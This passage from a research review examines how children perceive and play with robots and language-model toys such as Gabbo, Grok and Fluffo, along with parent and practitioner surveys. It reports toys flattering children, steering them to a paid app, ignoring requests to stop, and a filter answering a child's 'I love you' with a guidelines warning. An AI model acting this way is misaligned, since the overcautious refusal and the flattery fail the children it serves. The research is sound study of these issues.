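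Clark and Fischer, who compare robots to puppets, would explain the answers as make-believe. The Robovie researchers considered an earlier version of this argument and thought the children probably weren't pretending. The children stuck to their views through a long interview in which the researcher sometimes challenged them, and their behaviour fitted what they said. The researchers also cite an unpublished dissertation by Rachel Severson, who asked children aged seven and ten about a robot dinosaur called Pleo. If a child said that Pleo could feel, for instance, she asked whether the child had to pretend that it could. Children said they were pretending about a stuffed dog but not about Pleo.

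Severson's question addresses the ambiguity in the AIBO answers and makes it harder to argue that everything children say about robots is make-believe. But Pleo has touch sensors, so a child who says that Pleo really feels a hand on its back may be describing how the robot works.

Even if the children weren't pretending, they may not have formed a new category. Some of those who said "in between" may have been unsure, as many people are about whether a virus is alive. The rights most children gave Robovie are also fairly close to those of a pet. People buy and sell dogs and don't let them vote, but think it wrong to frighten them. Children could be stretching the category of "animal" to cover a machine that has no bodily functions but seems to have feelings.

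The answers also varied a lot from child to child. The researchers sorted the children into four groups by their overall views. The largest group, 29 children, attributed a mind, a social life and a good deal of moral standing to Robovie, while another group of 25 attributed little of any of these to it. If the children shared a new category for such machines, they would presumably agree more, although that category might take a generation of living with the machines to form.

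### Telling stories to a red panda

Robovie and AIBO are now old technology. *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, from December 2025, used Fluffo, an animated red panda that ran on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Fluffo supposedly lived in the nearby mountains. The 23 children were five and six, and only two had used an AI chatbot before, though 21 had used a smart speaker.

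Each child made a drawing with a parent, then told stories about it in three sessions of up to ten minutes: one with Fluffo, one with the parent and one with both. The children wore caps that shine near-infrared light into the head to measure changes in blood oxygen, a sign of brain activity. A researcher checked every line the model wrote before Fluffo spoke it.

Afterwards, the children answered yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and their parent could do, with five questions on each kind of ability. These are the average numbers of "yes" answers:

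| | Fluffo | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving, such as seeing and hearing | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Feeling emotions | 3.57 | 4.86 |
| Imagining, such as pretending and joking | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Knowing, such as understanding and learning | 4.44 | 4.85 |

Fluffo came closest to the parent on knowing things and was furthest behind on emotions. This ranking makes sense for a character that makes up stories and remembers what the child has just said. But the children had heard that Fluffo lived in the mountains, and they could ask early on about its favourite food, so some of their "yes" answers may have been about the red panda in the story rather than the software. The interview had no equivalent of Severson's question about pretending. The researchers also dropped the questions about wanting and intending because more than half of the children's data on them was missing.

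Of the 19 children who named a favourite session, eight chose the one with Fluffo alone, seven the one with Fluffo and their parent, and four the one with their parent alone. Half of the 20 children who said whom they wanted next time chose both Fluffo and their parent. Yet the children exchanged more than four times as many conversational turns per minute with their parent as with Fluffo. Checking each of Fluffo's lines probably slowed it down, so this comparison is weak evidence of how talkative children would be with an AI toy at home.

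The researchers measured activity in a region towards the front of the brain that is active when people think about what someone else knows or intends. Children who thought Fluffo could see and hear had more activity there when they were alone with it (a correlation of .68), but less when a parent was also present (−.66). The researchers suggest that a child who believes the character can perceive her works harder to understand it, and that a parent makes this easier by explaining odd replies.

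This is plausible, and if true, it would give parents a reason to join in. However, the session with both partners always came last, when the children were already used to Fluffo. The two correlations are also less independent than they look, because the researchers measured each session against the child's average across all three. A child who was above that average in one session had to be below it in another. Both correlations come from only 17 or 18 children.

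Children with more activity in this region when alone with Fluffo tended to say they were more scared. But very few were scared at all (the average was 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4), and the researchers, who call this analysis exploratory, asked only once, after all three sessions. The result is very weak evidence that chatbots frighten children, though it is a reason to ask about fear in a larger study.

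### Telling children what a robot lacks

Early attempts to keep children from overestimating what a machine can think and feel had little effect. Researchers explained to children how a robot worked, let them control it, or introduced it as a machine instead of a friend, but the children still attributed thoughts and feelings to it.

Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities*, suspected that these explanations had focused on the wrong thing, because a child can accept that people built a robot out of plastic and wires and still think it gets lonely. They therefore told children that the robot couldn't think, feel, want anything or know who it was.

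In one experiment, 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine each spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that chatted, danced and told a story. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. With half of the children, she commented on the topic, for example by saying that there are many more colours than anyone could name. With the other half, she talked about what Nao lacked. After Nao asked about the child's favourite colour, she explained that "robots don't have favorite things". Later she turned Nao away from the child, and it kept talking. The robot said the same things to both groups.

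The children then rated statements about Nao from 1 to 5. The differences were large for most beliefs about what Nao was and smaller for how children felt about it:

| | Heard what Nao lacks | Heard other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Nao is alive | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| Nao can think, choose and have emotions | 1.60 | 3.53 |
| Talking to Nao felt like being with a person | 3.46 | 3.78 |
| I trust Nao | 3.89 | 4.33 |
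| I feel close to Nao | 3.75 | 3.89 |

The difference in closeness could easily be due to chance, but with groups of this size, the explanations may also have reduced closeness slightly, by up to about 0.4 points. Still, children who had just heard 14 times that Nao was a machine without feelings mostly agreed that it was becoming their friend. University of Amsterdam (2021) quotes Caroline van Straten's conclusion that children might get the benefits of a relationship with a robot without anyone "deceiving" them.

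The drop in trust may be a good thing. The trust questions included whether Nao could keep a secret, and a child who doubts that may be better prepared for a toy that sends recordings to a company. But the researchers point out that Nao may have seemed less honest because it hadn't mentioned any of this itself.

When no adult is in the room, an AI toy would have to make the disclosure itself. Experiments in which a robot does this have had mixed results. Van Straten, Peter and Kühne worked with 168 children aged 7 to 10. In some sessions the robot described itself, in some the children could see that a person was operating it, and in others both or neither happened. Neither kind of disclosure changed how close the children felt to the robot or how much they trusted it, although those who knew about the operator thought the robot less autonomous and less human. In a later experiment by the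 same three researchers, which Kim and colleagues cite in the study described below, children trusted a robot less and felt less close to it when it acknowledged being a machine without human capacities. A toy's own disclosure may therefore work, but its effect seems to depend on what the toy says and perhaps how often.

Much of the Nao script would be false if an adult read it out about an AI toy. The experimenter told children that Nao couldn't respond to whatever came into their heads. To prove it, she had the child name pizza as a favourite food, and Nao could reply only about fries or pancakes. A toy with a language model could reply sensibly about pizza. It would also respond well in most other demonstrations that an eight-year-old could understand, so the adult would have to ask the child to believe that it has no feelings despite how it talks. It is an open question whether telling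 children this has the same effect without the demonstrations.

### Warm words and plain ones

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, varied how a chatbot talked. They recruited 284 parent-child pairs in the United States, with children aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two short conversations in which a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored her ideas for a group project. In both, the chatbot encourages her to raise the problem with the group.

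The "relational" chatbot speaks as a friend. It says, "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime," and later that it is proud of her. The "transparent" one refers to itself in the third person: "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting." It tells her what many students feel and what research shows.

Among those who expressed a view, 67% of the adolescents preferred the relational chatbot, 14% the transparent one and 19% liked both equally. Parents, choosing for their child, were more cautious, with 53% preferring the relational chatbot and 29% the transparent one. These figures leave out the 27 adolescents and 16 parents who didn't want to chat with either, as well as the few who weren't sure.

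The adolescents rated the relational chatbot as more human-like (4.03 against 3.30 on a five-point scale), more likeable and emotionally closer (3.62 against 2.83). They also trusted it slightly more (3.95 against 3.64), but this difference was less robust than the others when the researchers adjusted for factors such as previous chatbot use.

Kim and colleagues also report that the adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful. The average helpfulness ratings were 4.29 and 3.88, a bigger gap than the one for trust. This gap wasn't statistically significant in the researchers' model, but that doesn't show it is zero. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a chatbot could drop the language of friendship without becoming less helpful.

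It is also unclear which part of the relational style the adolescents liked. The two chatbots differ in warmth, in whether they say "I", in whether they admit to having no feelings and in what they promise. The transparent one also sounds a bit dry. Nobody read a conversation with a chatbot that was warm and funny, said plainly that it was a computer program, and didn't promise to be there forever. Such a chatbot might have done as well as the relational one, or the admission alone might have put adolescents off. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, and the choice of a style for younger children depends heavily on which is right.

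The result most relevant to safety is that adolescents who chose the relational chatbot had worse family relationships, according to their parents, than those who chose the transparent one (46.6 versus 51.9 on a scale where the average is 50). They also reported more stress and anxiety. Their relationships with other children were worse than those of adolescents who liked both styles. Kim and colleagues had predicted this, on the theory that people who lack support from others look for it in technology.

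The differences are moderate, and the comparison with the transparent chatbot depends on the roughly 35 adolescents who preferred it. Those who preferred the relational style were, as a group, only slightly below average on family relationships, so most of them weren't in trouble. The study also can't show whether anxious adolescents are drawn to warm chatbots or whether using such chatbots had made some of them more anxious. More than half of the sample had already used an AI companion app. Either way, a company that chose its chatbot's style by asking users what they liked would end up with the relational style, which appeals most to adolescents who lack support.

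### Twelve minutes and several months

All of these children either met the machine for less than an hour or only read about it. Constantinescu and colleagues warn of a "novelty effect" in such studies, where children may like the robot so much because most of them have never seen a complex one before. A child who hugs Robovie after 15 minutes might be bored with it by the third week, or far more attached to it.

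In *Kids' relationships and learning with social robots*, Kory Westlund describes a longer experiment in which 49 children each had eight weekly sessions of storytelling and conversation with a fluffy striped robot called Tega over a spring semester. The experiment tested whether children who formed a closer relationship with the robot were more engaged and learned more. Even this is very different from having a bear that the child sleeps with, because an adult brought the robot and took it away again.

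Kim and colleagues recommend that chatbots for young people repeatedly remind users that the chatbot has no feelings, but nobody in these experiments heard such reminders for more than one session. After two months, a child might have fully absorbed the point or might ignore the reminders.

Children's stated preferences are also a poor guide to what they will do. In the Nintendogs study, most children wanted to play with the virtual dog but thought another child would love the stuffed one. The same child might spend the afternoon with the virtual dog and want the stuffed one at bedtime, which a researcher would miss by asking only which toy she preferred. Similarly, a 13-year-old who likes a chatbot's warmth in a transcript about somebody else's group project may find it irritating when she is upset herself.

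The older robots differ from a language-model companion in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Robovie had a human operator, who could follow what a child said more reliably than speech recognition can, so children may have credited it with more understanding than they would a toy that mishears them. But Robovie gave every child practically the same lines, whereas a language model adapts to the child and may agree with or flatter her. The children also differed in experience, since few of the nine-year-olds who met Robovie could have grown up with a voice assistant, while most of the five-year-olds who met Fluffo had used one.

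A trial could address several of these problems by giving families the same AI toy for three months. In half of the homes, the toy's persona would claim to care about the child, while in the other half it would be equally warm but make no such claim. The toy's logs would record how often each child came back to it, but researchers would have to watch the children play to see what they did with its replies.

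## Observations of children playing with AI toys

The robots in most of the laboratory experiments followed a script, so they rarely said anything the researchers hadn't planned, whereas toys with a language model often do. In 2026, three research teams published accounts of how children respond to what these toys say.

The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson filmed preschool children with a talking soft toy called Gabbo. For *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Aayushi Dangol and colleagues at the University of Washington gave older children three toys from Gabbo's maker, Curio. Xiao and colleagues let schoolchildren use ToyTalk, the system described earlier, to design AI versions of familiar toys.

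| | London | Seattle | South-eastern United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 14, aged three to five | 8, aged 6 to 11 | 76, aged seven to nine |
| Toy | Gabbo | Gabbo, Grem and Grok | A familiar toy, as a talking character on a website |
| Who chose the character | Curio | Curio | Mostly the child |
| Exposure | Filmed play sessions | Two sessions with 45 minutes of activities in each | Two weeks of summer-school lessons |
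| Who else was there | Parents and researchers | Other children and researchers | Classmates and a teacher |

None of the teams gave a comparison group a silent toy, so their studies are better evidence of how these conversations go wrong, and what children do when that happens, than of how AI toys affect children.

### "I love you" and other things Gabbo couldn't handle

Restin (2026) compares Gabbo to a blue Game Boy with legs in *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support*. Goodacre and Gibson kept their study small so they could watch the play in detail. They worked with an early-years charity and focused on children from disadvantaged areas. After filming the play, they interviewed each child and a parent, and had the children draw to help the conversation. The project also consulted people who work with young children.

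When a five-year-old girl told the AI toy Gabbo that she loved it, the toy reminded her to "please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided" and asked how she would like to proceed. Restin attributes this reply to a child-safety filter on the OpenAI language model that the toy uses.

In Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* (2026), Gibson says that guardrails are important but that the toy's response was perhaps "an instance of overcompensation". She doesn't think a toy should tell a child that it loves her. She suggests that it could call the child's remark sweet, explain that it is "just a toy and a bot" without feelings like the child's, and invite a hug, though she adds that researchers would need to try this with families. Her suggested reply is warm and honest about what the toy is, a combination Kim and colleagues didn't include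 when they compared chatbot styles.

The filter also seems to have conflicted with the toy's persona. Gabbo is soft and friendly, and in Seattle it called itself a "play games kind of buddy", but a child who was friendly in return got a warning.

In another failure, a three-year-old boy said "I'm sad", which, according to Dezeen, the toy misheard as "you're sad". It told him not to worry, said that it was "a happy little bot" and asked what they should talk about next. That is a reasonable answer to "you're sad", but the boy had no way of knowing that the toy had misheard him. The researchers note that the reply may have signalled to him that his sadness was unimportant. Better speech recognition would have prevented this exchange, but Gabbo might have changed the subject even if it had heard him correctly, since its persona was designed to keep things fun.

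Pretend play went badly too. When a three-year-old offered Gabbo an imaginary present, it said, "I can't open the present," and changed the subject. Restin calls this child Evie and reports that when she tried to put Gabbo to bed, it told her it never got tired. *A super-duper awesome pet*, which also combined observed play with interviews of children and parents, stresses how important pretend play was to the three- to five-year-olds it studied.

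Gabbo's answer that it can't open the present still implies that there is a present, so it isn't quite a refusal to pretend. An adult with full hands might say the same thing and add, "Will you open it for me?" The game could have continued from there if the toy hadn't changed the subject.

Some pretend play did work. Restin describes an imaginary spaceship race between Gabbo and the girl who had told it she loved it. Gabbo suggested a countdown and said "Three", she said "Two, one", and Gabbo finished with "Blast off!" A countdown may suit a language model because everyone knows what comes next, whereas what was in Evie's box was up to her to make up.

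Even simple conversation was often difficult. Gabbo didn't listen while it was speaking, so the children couldn't interrupt it. It also treated a pause of about a second as the end of a turn, so it sometimes cut children off when they stopped halfway through a sentence to think, as young children often do. Several children became visibly frustrated.

The toy also mistook parents' voices for the child's, which is likely to happen with any toy that turns speech into text without recording who spoke. The researchers advise parents to join in, but a toy like this may follow the conversation less well when they do.

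Despite all this, most of the children liked Gabbo. They hugged and kissed it and said they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. A few said they didn't enjoy playing with it because it misunderstood them.

Goodacre cautions that the affection may simply reflect the children's vivid imaginations. She also sees the potential for children to form an unhealthy relationship with a toy that, in one practitioner's words, "they think loves them back, but doesn't". Children kiss silent bears too, so the kisses alone don't favour either interpretation. The hide-and-seek suggestion looks more like pretending, since a child playing it with a soft toy usually has to do the hiding for both of them. Asking children whether they had to pretend that the toy could feel, as Rachel Severson did with the robot dinosaur, would be more informative than the hugs.

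### Getting to know a rocket

The eight children in Seattle belonged to KidsTeam UW, a group that designs technology with adult researchers, so they were used to trying out products and criticising them. In two sessions in October 2025, they split into small groups, each with one toy and at least one adult. The researchers analysed about 262 minutes of video, along with conversation logs from the toys' app. The children's names below are pseudonyms.

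At first, the children treated the toys rather like new classmates, asking their names, birthdays and favourite colours. Grok, a plush rocket, gave its birthday as 28 August and proposed a "mini rocket party". When a toy told one group of three that its favourite number was seven, the children squealed and Ivy hugged it. Logan said they now knew three things about it. Ivy corrected him: "We know four things about it. It doesn't know Taylor Swift." She later asked Gabbo for its phone number and was disappointed that it didn't have one.

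These questions don't show that the children thought the toy was a person. Marjorie Taylor's interviewers ask children much the same things about their imaginary companions, and the children make up the answers. Jason Yip, one of the Seattle researchers, says in UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) that "the script has been flipped". In Seattle, the children asked the questions and the toy generated the answers.

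The children also wanted to know what the toys could do physically. Elias tickled one toy's toes and wished it would laugh, but it said it couldn't be tickled. Another toy said it couldn't draw, and Logan wrote this down and said he would have liked to see how it drew. Owen put two toys next to each other to see whether they could hold a conversation, but they made only unconnected remarks.

The toys did not play along with some of the roles the children offered them. When children told a toy to "get mad" or asked whether they could put it in timeout, it replied that it was there to chat and have fun. Vygotsky's account predicts this kind of limit on play, since a child can pretend a silent rocket is naughty without the toy contradicting them.

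### Trying to make it stop

The researchers had told the children to say "go to sleep" to end a conversation. Elias first said "Go to bed", which didn't work, and then asked the toy to go to bed "for like two seconds", but it kept suggesting activities. He told it, "I just want you to go to sleep right now," and the toy stopped only after an adult gave more help. Elias complained afterwards that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times".

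"Go to sleep" is an awkward command for switching off a soft toy, because children often play at putting toys to bed and might switch it off by accident. If a child does want the toy to be quiet but uses slightly different words, it responds by suggesting another game.

Children had similar trouble with music. Nina held her group's toy close to her face and asked twice for a song. When nothing happened, she banged it on the head and said, "wake up". Eventually it played a song that she and her friends disliked. They told it to stop, then said "go to sleep" several times, louder each time, while shaking and hitting it. In another group, Joon politely asked Gabbo for a different song, then said "stop" several times and finally tried "go to sleep". At other times the toys answered requests for music by telling children to use the Curio app, which Joon and Malik called "advertising".

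The toys also lost track of conversations. When Nina asked Grem for a story and told it to continue, it either stayed silent or asked what she would like to do today. She couldn't tell whether it had heard her, was still working on a reply or had switched off, and she decided, "Yeah, this thing does not work."

Before they gave up, the children tried repeating themselves, speaking louder and calling the toy by name. One told it, "Stop. You're arrested." Elias and Owen had the most success when they stopped trying to control Grok. It kept offering to do something funny, so they asked for a joke and got one about a rocket school. The moment was pleasant, but the boys got there by choosing from what the toy offered.

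The soft toy's shape probably wasn't the problem. Joon said that Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, interrupted less and answered faster, and that an Alexa with a stuffed toy attached would be "fine".

### Ugly, dumb and evil

Several children began to insult the toys, calling them "ugly" and "dumb", and Ivy joked about throwing one in the ocean or sending it to the dump. When Elias told Grok, "I'm smarter than you," it agreed that he was really smart. He then said that he was in college and Grok was in pre-K, and it offered to have some fun in pre-K. Logan asked a toy whether it was evil. When it said no, he asked, "Is that what an evil person would say?" and it replied, "You got me there."

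Joon went further and said repeatedly that he wanted to "kill" Grok. The toy heard "killing rocks" and answered with unrelated information.

Dangol and colleagues think the hostility grew because it had no consequences. Other children would object or leave, but the toys apologised, offered flattery or suggested a game. The researchers ask whether toys could set boundaries or "signal discomfort".

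The absence of consequences may have contributed, but the children had other reasons. Joon drew Grok in the water as a punishment because it "did not work" and "did not listen", which suggests he was angry with a faulty product. The children were also in groups, where an insult gets a laugh. Children may also treat a toy roughly without any of these reasons. In the AIBO study, preschoolers handled the silent stuffed dog roughly far more often than the robot. Testing the researchers' explanation would require comparing a toy that calmly objects to insults with one that responds cheerfully to everything, and ensuring that both recognize speech equally well.

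Winnicott's theory offers limited support for making the toy show discomfort, because a hurt reply would probably count as retaliation. But a toy that hears "rocks" hasn't detected an attack, so it is much like the bland toy discussed earlier. A toy that said it was hurt would create a different problem, because children might believe it, as many of those who heard Robovie complain about the closet seem to have.

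### A stuffie that knows 12 times 12

Joon and Logan gave their toy harder and harder sums. Joon eventually asked about "5.2 sixtillion to the power of 5". He cheered when the toy said it wasn't sure what he was asking. Logan was less comfortable with the answers it got right, saying, "It's weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12."

Dangol and colleagues interpret this as a clash between the toy's apparent intelligence and its soft, cuddly form. A more specific reason may be that children tend to look after their personified toys, as studies of imaginary companions found, and this is hard when the toy is better at multiplication than the child. Elias may have insisted that Grok belonged in pre-K to make it the less capable one again. This interpretation rests on remarks by two boys, however, and a younger child who didn't know the answer to 12 times 12 might not find it strange that a toy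 did.

### How the children ended the comics

The researchers also gave the children unfinished comics about an AI toy and asked what would happen next. Each child completed at least three of the seven scenarios.

In one story, a child tells the toy a secret and the toy later brings it up in front of the family. Elias drew himself angrily confronting the toy and then throwing it in the trash. Ivy was disappointed rather than angry. She thought the toy should apologise, left it alone in the playroom and decided not to tell it any more secrets. Her ending matches the earlier prediction, drawn from Winnicott, that children will stop confiding in a toy once they learn that others can hear.

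In another, the toy has forgotten the names of the child's friends and offers to extend its memory for a fee. Sofia accepted its excuse that the school year was a long time ago, but asked, "ok good point but would I really need to pay $4.99 a month?" She was negotiating with the toy as though it had set the price. If children generally do this, they may think a request for money comes from a friend instead of a company. One child's comic is weak evidence for that, but the possibility is a good reason not to let a toy sell anything.

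A third comic was about a toy that tells a familiar story differently the second time. Ivy kept prompting the toy until it told the right version, about a robot sailing across the Milky Way. Joon threw the toy into the ocean, labelled it "bad quality" and added that "Grok is overpriced".

Sofia also completed a comic in which the toy calls an upset child a "cry baby". She confronted it and then asked her sister for help. The toy overheard them and said, "I heard you but sure."

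In another scenario, a parent repairs a damaged toy, and its voice then comes out of a different plush toy. Unfortunately, the findings don't include any child's ending to this story. The scenario raises the question, left open by the copying-machine experiments, of whether a child would accept the same memories in a new body as the same friend.

The comics show what children can imagine. Each scenario stopped at a moment of trouble, which invites a dramatic ending. The same child could also react very differently from one moment to the next. Ivy, for example, hugged a toy, joked about dumping it in the ocean and, in her comic, patiently helped it remember a story.

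By the end of these sessions, several of the children seemed more annoyed than attached. Dangol warns in UW News that such toys could "manipulate the kids into attachment". That is possible over a longer period, but it isn't mainly what happened here.

### Toys the children designed

In the ToyTalk study, second and third graders at five schools in low-income areas chose the toy's character themselves. Of the 71 toys that Xiao and colleagues could identify, 33 were stuffed animals. The rest included vehicles, dolls, media characters and a tennis ball.

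Most often, the toys were meant to help or look after people, for instance by cleaning up, assisting with homework or protecting someone (29 of 71 toys, 40.8%). Sixteen were meant to provide company or emotional support, and another 16 were meant to be partners for games and adventures. Eight had powers such as flying or freezing time.

When asked what the toy should be like, 67.6% of the children used words for warmth or happiness, such as "kind" and "caring". Playful or funny qualities came next at 40.8%, and children rarely mentioned intelligence. They also wrote rules that the toy mustn't be rude, say bad words or bully anyone (57.7% of the designs), and that it mustn't hurt people physically or emotionally (38.0%).

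These toys are much nicer than many imaginary friends, and none seems as disagreeable as Elfi Welfi, the tiny invisible vet. But the children designed them at school, on worksheets with lists of words to choose from, and they may have known what a teacher would like to read. Children invent imaginary friends without a worksheet. The percentages may therefore reflect what children think a good toy should be like more than which toy they would enjoy most.

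Once the toys could talk, the children questioned them thoroughly. The researchers classified about 61% of 2,539 messages from 68 children as tests of the toy:

| What the message tested | Share of tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who the toy is | 33.2% | "What is your special job?" |
| What it knows | 32.2% | "What is the largest dinosaur?" |
| What it can do | 21.5% | "Can you eat fried worms?" |
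| What it remembers | 9.1% | "What's my name?" |
| How it relates to the child | 4.0% | "Do you trust me?" |

The 61% is probably higher than it would be at home, because the teachers gave the children questions to try and taught a lesson on catching AI mistakes. The researchers also defined a test broadly, so a child who asked about the toy's favourite food counted as testing it, even if she was just making conversation.

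Nineteen of the 68 children deliberately told their toy something false to see whether it would agree. One insisted that the caterpillar in *The Very Hungry Caterpillar* ate two pears on Wednesday, and the toy said the caterpillar ate them on Tuesday. The child then added a rule telling the toy to correct mistakes and repeated the false claim.

Other children told the toy something new about itself and later checked whether it remembered. One girl wrote, "my name is Isabella your name is Mia". The next day she asked for the toy's name, and it answered "Mia".

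### Correcting a toy instead of changing its settings

Xiao and colleagues found 58 episodes, involving 30 children, in which a toy clearly departed from what the child expected. In 36 of them, the toy forgot something or contradicted what the child had established about it. Children corrected, reminded or clarified in 48 of the episodes, sometimes by telling the toy who it was ("Your name is Will"). In 17 they then checked whether the correction had worked. They gave up in five and changed the toy's settings in only three.

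Telling a toy its name is what one would do with a forgetful friend, but the toy may still lose the name. ToyTalk always gave its model the child's saved settings, along with the 12 most recent messages and a summary of everything before that. A name the child mentioned only in conversation, and not saved in the settings, could disappear if the summary left it out.

Changing the settings didn't reliably help. One child had made the toy a fisherman, but the toy said it wasn't one. The child rewrote its purpose and asked, "What about now?" The answer was still wrong, so the child rewrote the purpose again. Children who stuck to conversation may not have understood the settings, or may have reasonably judged that talking was quicker.

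Winnicott wrote that a comfort object must not change unless the child changes it. The ToyTalk children were much older than his babies, and few of the characters were comfort objects, but many children still tried to restore what they had decided about the toy. They wouldn't have needed to do this with a silent bear, whose name stays the same unless someone changes it.

ToyTalk ran a small language model, and a better one would probably forget less. For the lesson on mistakes, teachers switched on a feature that added factual errors to some replies. The toys existed only on a website, so the study also can't show what happens when a child can hug or throw the character.

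### If the toys worked well

Many of the failures in London and Seattle look fixable. Companies could make toys that wait longer before replying, let children interrupt, and accept any sensible way of saying "stop". Pretend play may be fixable too. In ToyTalk, a child asked a toy Lamborghini what would happen if something fell on its windshield, and the toy said it would have trouble seeing the road. If a small model can pretend to be a damaged car, Gabbo's trouble with an imaginary gift probably came more from its instructions or filters than from the limits of the technology.

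But a toy that pretends well can also take over. Suppose Gabbo had unwrapped Evie's present and thanked her for the lovely kite. The game would have gone more smoothly, but Gabbo would have decided what was in the box, a decision Evie would have made with a silent toy. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) gives the rule that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy". Nobody has measured such a proportion, but a toy could follow the rule here by asking "What is it?", which would keep the game going and let Evie decide what was in the box.

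Goodacre worries that children may tell a toy about their feelings instead of telling an adult, and then get no comfort from either. A toy that recognised "I'm sad" and answered kindly could comfort the child, but a child who felt better might then have less reason to look for a parent. The toy could suggest telling Mum, but nobody has tested whether a three-year-old would do so.

A toy that forgets what a child said a minute ago can't reveal much in front of her family. Secrets would matter more if the toys worked better, because a toy with an excellent memory could repeat them. Companies would also still have reasons to charge for that memory and to make the toy hard to switch off.

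The breakdowns also had some value. Joon learned something about his toy's limits when he found a sum it couldn't do, and Nina concluded that hers didn't work. A toy that broke down less often would give children fewer clues that they were talking to a machine. It would probably also face less hostility from children who felt unheard, though not necessarily from those who were bored or wanted to make their friends laugh.

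Age may not fully explain why the three groups of children behaved differently. The youngest hugged Gabbo and offered it presents, while the older ones quizzed their toys and, in Seattle, insulted them. But the London children played with a parent nearby, while the Seattle children played in front of one another. Insults were also much less prominent in the ToyTalk results, even though those children were about the same age as many of the Seattle group. The ToyTalk children may have been kinder to characters they had made themselves, or less willing to be rude on a school computer.

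Together, the studies cover 98 children, most of whom used a website instead of a talking plush toy. Both studies of real AI toys used toys from a single manufacturer, Curio, so a flaw in its speech recognition or persona could appear in both and look like a general fact about AI toys.

None of the studies followed a child for more than two weeks, and adults were always around. A child with Gabbo at home might have grown bored with it by then, learned to speak in a way it understood, or started taking it to bed. Safety testers have held longer conversations with AI toys than these children did, but they were trying to make the toys misbehave, which few children do for hours at a time.

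## Surveys and interviews with parents, teachers and young people

Surveys and interviews can cover life at home, which the play sessions couldn't show, and can include thousands of people. But much of the evidence they provide is only indirectly about AI toys. The American parents described below were judging a hypothetical product from a description, and the young people were mostly talking about chatbots.

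### Ten parents and a playmate that didn't exist

*Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026) reports video interviews of about an hour each with 10 American parents, recruited between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers asked how the children played, then read out a short description of an AI chatbot that joins in pretend play. The description didn't specify whether the chatbot was a toy, an app or something else, so each parent had to imagine the details. The researchers also showed parents two storyboards of borderline situations, based on risks from earlier studies, and asked for their reactions.

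Five of the ten parents were broadly against their children using AI. Three wanted to join in the play, and two wanted to find out how the system worked. These counts don't measure how common each view is among parents, because the researchers found the participants through convenient contacts and referrals. Nine of the parents had a graduate or professional degree, and seven had household incomes of at least $150,000. One was an AI researcher and another studied AI ethics.

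Several parents welcomed AI because they found pretend play hard work. One recalled that it took "a lot of mental energy" to think like a child. In Harris's simulation account, a child makes roughly the same effort on behalf of her bear. Five parents thought AI could make playing together easier, for instance by suggesting a character or the next turn in a story. If the parent reads the suggestion and speaks the part, the child never has to talk to the AI, so the family wouldn't need an AI toy or face Gabbo's problems with mishearing and interrupting children.

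Four parents thought a child could use AI to practise social situations. One imagined it preparing a child to meet other children, and another wanted it to have "healthy disagreements" with the child. A third parent assumed the opposite: "You're never gonna have a conflict with your AI robot." Either could be right, since a developer can write a persona that argues or one that gives in.

Parents were also torn about using AI as a babysitter. Four imagined it keeping the children occupied while the parents got something done, and one thought this would be better than YouTube. But seven wanted it to do more than fill a child's time, so at least one parent must have held both views. One said they would feel like "a guilty parent" if they left the play to an AI.

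The parents most wanted to keep AI out of their children's close relationships. Nine feared that it could weaken those relationships, particularly if a child became emotionally attached to the AI. Eight worried that it might replace an important person, such as a parent or best friend. One parent thought an AI partner could help build an imaginary world but shouldn't help the child decide what to do about school.

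The same parent would accept a sad character if it had been hurt in the story, but not one that seemed depressed and took the child out of the game. By that standard, Robovie's complaint about the closet would be unacceptable, because the robot was objecting to its own treatment rather than playing a part the child had given it.

Another parent pointed out that children grow out of dolls and stuffed animals, and worried that they wouldn't grow out of something so human-like. Winnicott's theory suggests a similar risk, but the parent could only guess about the future.

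Nine parents felt they would have to keep the AI safe themselves, with measures such as time limits, approved characters and alerts. One wanted to be told about "overwhelmingly positive sentiments" as well as negative ones. Oh and colleagues warn that too many alerts could make parents miss the important ones, and that close monitoring conflicts with a growing child's need for privacy. In Ivy's comic, she stops telling the toy secrets after it repeats one, which suggests that some children would notice the monitoring.

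The researchers acknowledge that they mentioned parental control when they introduced the idea, which may have led parents to think of it. The storyboards could also have led parents to think of other risks. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what might stop a parent from buying an AI toy than of how the toy would affect a child.

### People who work with under-fives

Besides filming children with Gabbo, the Cambridge researchers consulted early-years practitioners, such as nursery staff, who work with children up to the age of five. They ran a survey, then focus groups and a workshop. Nineteen leaders of children's charities also took part in the later stages.

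In the survey, 69% of respondents said the sector needed more guidance on AI, and nearly half didn't know where to find reliable information about AI safety for young children, according to the University of Cambridge. AcademicJobs reports only 39 respondents, so 69% would be about 27 people. The university had invited anyone who worked or volunteered with young children to respond, and people who were already uneasy about AI may have been more likely to do so. It is also easy to agree that more guidance would be welcome. The figures are a reasonable basis for writing some guidance, but not for estimating the views of the whole profession.

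*Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, an account of the consultation, reports that practitioners in the discussions thought AI toys might have a role in language and communication but were unsuitable as friends. A company could follow this by never having the toy call itself the child's friend. It couldn't stop the child from deciding that the toy was one, as children do with teddy bears that don't talk, and a three-year-old may well grow fond of a toy that is good at getting her to talk.

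Practitioners feared that the toys might weaken privacy and safeguarding, and that poorer children would miss out on them. *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide*, from the child poverty charity the Childhood Trust, stresses the second fear. Both fears make sense if nobody knows yet whether the toys help, but if the toys turn out to be harmful, a high price would protect the children who couldn't afford them.

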